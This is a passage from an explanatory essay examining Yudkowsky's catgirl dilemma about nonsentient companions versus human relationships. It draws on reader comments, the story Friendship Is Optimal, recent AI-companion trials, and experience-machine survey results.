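| The Garden Suburb | 4 | 5 | It is dull, but people there can love each other. |
| The Shipyard | 8 | 8 | People have friends, rivals and work they care about. |
| The Carnival | 7 | 1 | The guests' fun depends on captive staff. |

The lair scores 6 for fun and 3 for overall value. A hedonist would object to the 3, but anyone who accepts these scores gets two different floors. The Carnival meets only the floor for fun, and the Garden Suburb meets only the floor for overall value. The lair's overall value is below the 5 that the judge requires, but the lair still shows how much fun a future ought to offer.

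Yudkowsky's advice to choose the lair over any duller future no longer works for the Suburb. Switching from the Suburb to the lair would raise fun from 4 to 6 but lower overall value from 5 to 3. The judge would do better to keep the Suburb and replace the lecture with a boat race.

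## Can a life of pleasure without other people be good enough?

The judge in the last example gave the lair a 3 for overall value because its owner has no real company. Many commenters on *Interpersonal Entanglement* would have given it a higher score. Some thought a catgirl could be excellent company, and others thought the owner would find company elsewhere. Hedonists object more generally that company matters only for the pleasure it brings.

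### Could a catgirl be better company than a person?

The reader who brought up chess computers thought Yudkowsky had imagined catgirls who weren't challenging enough. A chess program plays to win, and the world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any human. The reader suggested designing a partner in the same spirit, by first working out what makes a person's life go well and then searching for the mind that would do most to bring that about. Human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds, so the best partner for someone might be nothing like a human. The reader admitted that having a human partner might turn out to be enormously valuable. But if it isn't, insisting on one could deprive people of a great deal, and the reader wanted Yudkowsky to be honest about how much.

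Yudkowsky answered that an owner who feels sympathy for a catgirl has fooled himself or changed his values, and an owner who doesn't is missing out. He compared the lair to a holodeck, the simulated environment in *Star Trek*, and thought that knowing the people around you aren't real has to change either your feelings or your values.

The first half of the dilemma overlooks that people can care about someone they know isn't real. Readers cry over characters in novels, and nobody thinks they are deceiving themselves or have changed their values. The owner of a catgirl could feel tenderly towards her in the same way. But most people want someone to love them back, and he would know that she didn't. A chess computer can replace a human opponent if all you want is good moves, but another reader pointed out that you would still miss playing with your friends.

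Some people may not mind living without other people. One reader would happily take a perfectly tailored nonsentient partner, but would rather edit themselves to stop needing other people. The dilemma gives that reader no reason to refuse, because they would lose nothing they care about.

In the 2013 reread of the post, *Seq Rerun Interpersonal Entanglement*, one participant wondered whether most people want sophisticated relationships. They had seen no evidence of it, and noted that people tend to choose partners from their own class and culture. They compared love with hunting, which every able-bodied person once had to do and which people now do for recreation. Someone replied that people can get the rewards of hunting, such as feeling capable, in other ways, but that nothing so far has replaced other people. They also distinguished what people value from what is good for them, since people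 might undervalue relationships and be worse off for it.

The point about class and culture is weak evidence, since people who share both can still have complicated marriages. The reply is stronger, but it doesn't rule out that a future catgirl could succeed where everything else has failed.

### Why not make the companion a person?

The owner could escape the dilemma if the catgirl had feelings. One reader turned down Yudkowsky's psychological nudges in favour of a catgirl who was both optimised and sentient. Another expected most people to want the same. This reader argued that even someone who only wanted a companion that *seemed* sentient would probably end up with a sentient one, because that is the easiest way to make the act convincing. These companions would have lives of their own and join society like anyone else, so men and women wouldn't drift apart.

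The reader was drawing on Yudkowsky's own arguments about philosophical zombies, which are imagined beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness. Yudkowsky thinks they are impossible, but that doesn't rule out a catgirl without consciousness, because a catgirl needn't be a physical copy of a human. A machine that works differently might act affectionate without feeling anything, and nobody knows whether it could keep that up for a lifetime.

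Ten years before the catgirl post, in the email *Artificial Companions*, Yudkowsky (1999) resisted the idea that a capable companion must be a person. His correspondent Billy Brown had said that a working sexbot would be at least as smart as a cat, and that adding speech, personality software and domestic skills would bring it uncomfortably close to being a real person. Yudkowsky replied that a cat with all those additions is still a cat.

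People might not get the companions they would have preferred, either. One reader suggested that if simple catgirls arrive before artificial people, companies may shape customers' tastes until they prefer the simple kind.

Making the companion a person also revives the objection to creating people to serve, which Yudkowsky set aside in 2009. The story *Friendship Is Optimal*, by a writer known as Iceman, takes this arrangement to an extreme. According to TV Tropes, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and the studio builds an AI version of the character Princess Celestia. Her only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", with their consent.

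People in the story upload their minds and live as ponies, and the AI creates a new circle of friends for each of them. In *Varieties of Doom*, a November 2025 essay that links to the catgirl post, John David Pressman describes these friends as full people who matter as much as the person they were made for, but who exist only to fill roles in that person's life.

Pressman was writing about the fear that machines will satisfy every human desire better than another human could. People might then be left alone with their own inferiority, since nobody would have a reason to put up with them when the AI was available. In the story, the AI could keep everyone company herself. Pressman supposed that she makes friends for them instead because most people would resent looking all day at someone better than them at everything, and that she expects them to forget her once they are absorbed in a new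 social circle. Pressman thought she was probably right, but being right about how people would react doesn't make the arrangement good. Pressman called the story only "quasi-utopian" and observed that, although it is nominally horror, it mainly makes readers want to live there.

Pressman also described everyone in this world as the AI in disguise, which is hard to reconcile with the friends being full people. If the AI is only playing the friends, the uploaded person is in the same situation as someone in the volcano lair, with more convincing companions. Yudkowsky's dilemma no longer applies if the friends are people, because the uploaded person then has real company.

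The complaint would then be that the friends were made to like someone, as the woman in *Failed Utopia #4-2* was. A friend's affection is worth having partly because they might have preferred somebody else. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shape their tastes, but ordinary people aren't usually raised to satisfy one particular stranger, and they can leave if they stop liking that person.

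### Would the owner ever come out?

The scenario doesn't confine the owner to his lair. One reader pointed out that he could take his private hoverjet at any time to meet another lair owner who was bored. If he took a million years to get bored, he could join social institutions that were by then a million years old.

Being able to leave by hoverjet is a good answer to the fear that catgirls would trap people, as long as the owner can still get bored and has somebody to visit. Yudkowsky's friend planned to remove his own ability to get bored, which would leave him no reason to use the hoverjet. And if every lair is equally pleasant, the first people to come out may find hardly anyone else around and go back in.

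The same reader asked whether somebody at the dawn of farming had worried about the grain silo, which supplied food without the honest work of tracking and gathering. The reader thought such a person would have been right that easy food would destroy the old idea of being human, as a chick destroys its egg by hatching. The comparison is a reminder that a real loss can be worth it, but it doesn't show that giving up human lovers would be, because farmers still had each other.

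Other readers didn't see why anyone had to choose between catgirls and human partners. One said the correct decision was to have both. Another compared catgirls with pornography. People generally think it is sad if someone has pornography and no relationships, but not if someone in a happy relationship occasionally watches some, and this reader expected the same to be true of an occasional catgirl. A third suggested building catgirls that teach men how to get on with women, which should be much easier than building an ideal partner.

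Yudkowsky mainly objected to catgirls replacing people, so his objection is much weaker if they only supplement human company. But they might not remain a supplement. One reader expected the technology to improve until it became a superstimulus, an exaggerated version of something people evolved to want, and almost everyone chose it. Yudkowsky was also willing to leave people somewhat frustrated. When another reader accused him of wanting to keep everyone a little hungry so that they would appreciate their food, he agreed, provided it was only a little.

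### What about people who have nobody?

A nonsentient lover doesn't replace a human partner for someone who has none. One reader asked whether a nonsentient lover or involuntary celibacy was better for the losers in the mating game. Someone answered that celibacy might be worse, but that both were pretty bad. The reply was that only a person doing fairly well could see so little difference between them.

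As a third option, others proposed courtesans, an AI that gives dating advice, or an AI matchmaker. The objection to courtesans was that if you have to pay them, they probably don't want the arrangement. The matchmaker was more popular.

A civilisation that can build catgirls could presumably build a superb matchmaker too, so when designing a utopia we should compare the lair with good human relationships, not with loneliness. Loneliness is still the relevant comparison for a lonely person today, for whom a companion with no feelings might be the best available. It would be cruel to deny them that companion on the grounds that love between two people is more complex.

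This has become a practical question. Knox, Bradford and colleagues write in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) that large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, increasingly provide forms of companionship.

There is some evidence that these companions help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. This finding is about how people feel afterwards, whereas Yudkowsky worried that they would stop seeing each other.

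Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested this more directly in a 2025 randomised trial. They assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their dealings with family and friends, but the researchers couldn't randomise how humanlike it seemed.

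In a larger trial from the same year, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or talked and what kind of conversation they had, but let them decide how long to spend. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. Heavy use may have made them withdraw from other people, or people who were already withdrawn may have used it more.

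Guingrich and Graziano's trial is better evidence about displacement because it had a comparison group without a chatbot. It found no evidence that brief daily use reduces human contact. But using a chatbot for ten minutes a day for three weeks is very different from moving into the volcano lair, and a trial of 183 people is too small to rule out a modest effect.

Studies of these products can test whether artificial companions displace human ones, but not whether Yudkowsky's claim about value is right. If a much longer trial found that people gave up their friends for chatbots and were happier, Yudkowsky would say it confirmed his fears, and a hedonist would call it a success.

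Philosophers disagree about the value of such companions too. John Danaher argued in 2019 that a robot could be a real friend if it consistently behaved like one, since behaviour is all we have to go on with human friends as well. Yi Ng argued in *The Asymmetrical Friend* (2025) that AI systems only simulate companionship, and that a complete bond needs transactional, reciprocal and formative dimensions. Danaher's argument is a good reason to be unsure which machines have feelings, but it is a weaker defence of the lair, because catgirls are defined as having none.

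### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a purer version of the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted by stimulating your brain while you floated in a tank. You might feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you couldn't tell that it wasn't happening. Nozick asked whether you would plug in.

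Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and his argument against hedonism depends on that refusal. If pleasure were all that mattered to us, we would have no reason to stay out of a machine that offers more of it than real life. But we do have a reason, so pleasure can't be all that matters to us.

He gave three reasons for refusing:

- We want to write the novel, and feeling as if we had written it isn't enough.
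- It matters to us what we are like. Someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or witty, or anything else in particular.
- We want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

The lair does better than Nozick's experience machine on all three counts. Its owner really lives in a volcano, and if he builds a telescope on the rim, he will see real stars. Only his love life resembles the machine, because he feels loved although nobody loves him. He may also find it hard to be kind when no one around him can benefit from it. Someone who cares more about real stars than real lovers could therefore accept everything Nozick said and still think the lair a decent place to live.

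Hedonists usually reply that our reluctance to plug into the experience machine is a poor guide to what is valuable. We may worry that the machine will break down or feel guilty about leaving our families, even though the thought experiment tells us to ignore such things. We have also spent our lives learning that illusions tend to end badly, and we can't set that lesson aside for an imaginary case. On this view, people care about reality because doing so has generally made them happier, and they then mistake reality for something good in itself.

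In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce argued for using biotechnology to abolish suffering and raise everyone's normal mood far above today's. People would still have better and worse days, which would guide their choices, but even the worse days would feel wonderful. They would need no tank and could keep their marriages, friends and ambitions, so refusing Nozick's machine gives no one a reason to refuse Pearce's proposal.

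Pearce's proposal doesn't give a hedonist a reason to prefer human company. If biotechnology can make a person blissful in a marriage, it can presumably make him equally blissful alone with a catgirl. A hedonist then has to say that the two lives are equally good for him. Many people will find that hard to believe, and Yudkowsky certainly would.

### What do people choose?

Nozick didn't survey people about the experience machine, but later researchers did, partly to check for status quo bias, our tendency to prefer whatever situation we are already in. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene proposed a version that reverses the choice. You wake in a white room in 2659 and learn that your whole life so far has been a program on an experience machine. You can leave, or go back and forget the interruption. If you would refuse to plug in but would also refuse to leave, a love of reality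 can't be your only motive.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) gave 72 American undergraduates a reversed choice of this kind in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, and some that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

In a paper first published in 2017, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the classic experience machine with two pills, in case people simply distrust the machinery. One was an "experience pill" and the other was a "functioning pill" that improves what a person can do. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked about a machine that gives everybody pure pleasure with no simulated world.

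| Researcher | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Leave the machine, knowing nothing about real life | 54% would leave |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for a prison | 13% would leave |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for riches in Monaco | 50% would leave |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter the classic machine | 29% would enter |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take the experience pill | 53% would take it |
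| Hindriks and Douven | Take the functioning pill | 89% would take it |
| Inglis | Put everybody on a pure-pleasure machine | 5.3% thought this a good future |

De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine largely because they prefer what they are used to. His results do show that people care less about reality than Nozick's version suggests. If the students had valued contact with reality above everything else, nearly all of them would have left, even for prison. But status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, because about half of the students were ready to abandon the only life they remembered. The groups were also small. If De Brigard divided his 72 students evenly, the 13% who chose prison were three people.

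The oddest result is that slightly fewer people chose to leave for a life of luxury in Monaco than for a life they knew nothing about. A hedonist would expect the opposite. Perhaps the students didn't want to lose the friends and family they remembered, even after learning that none of them were real. If so, the owner of a catgirl might be just as reluctant to give her up, and his reluctance would be weak evidence that she was good for him.

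Replacing the machine with a pill raised acceptance from 29% to 53%, so some of the resistance was to machines. But far more people wanted to be able to do things than wanted pleasant experiences, so the pill results still fit Nozick's first reason. Inglis took the 5.3% as evidence against hedonism, and Hindriks and Douven interpreted their own results the same way.

All of this is evidence about what people want, or what they tell researchers they want. It counts more strongly against the claim that people care only about pleasure than against the claim that only pleasure is good for them. A hedonist can reply that the majority is mistaken, as Yudkowsky would if a majority voted for catgirls.

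None of these surveys separated the desire for real people from the desire for other real things, either. A student who chose to leave De Brigard's machine might have wanted real friends, real achievements, or the truth. To test Yudkowsky's claim, a survey would have to offer people a life in which everything is real except the person who loves them.
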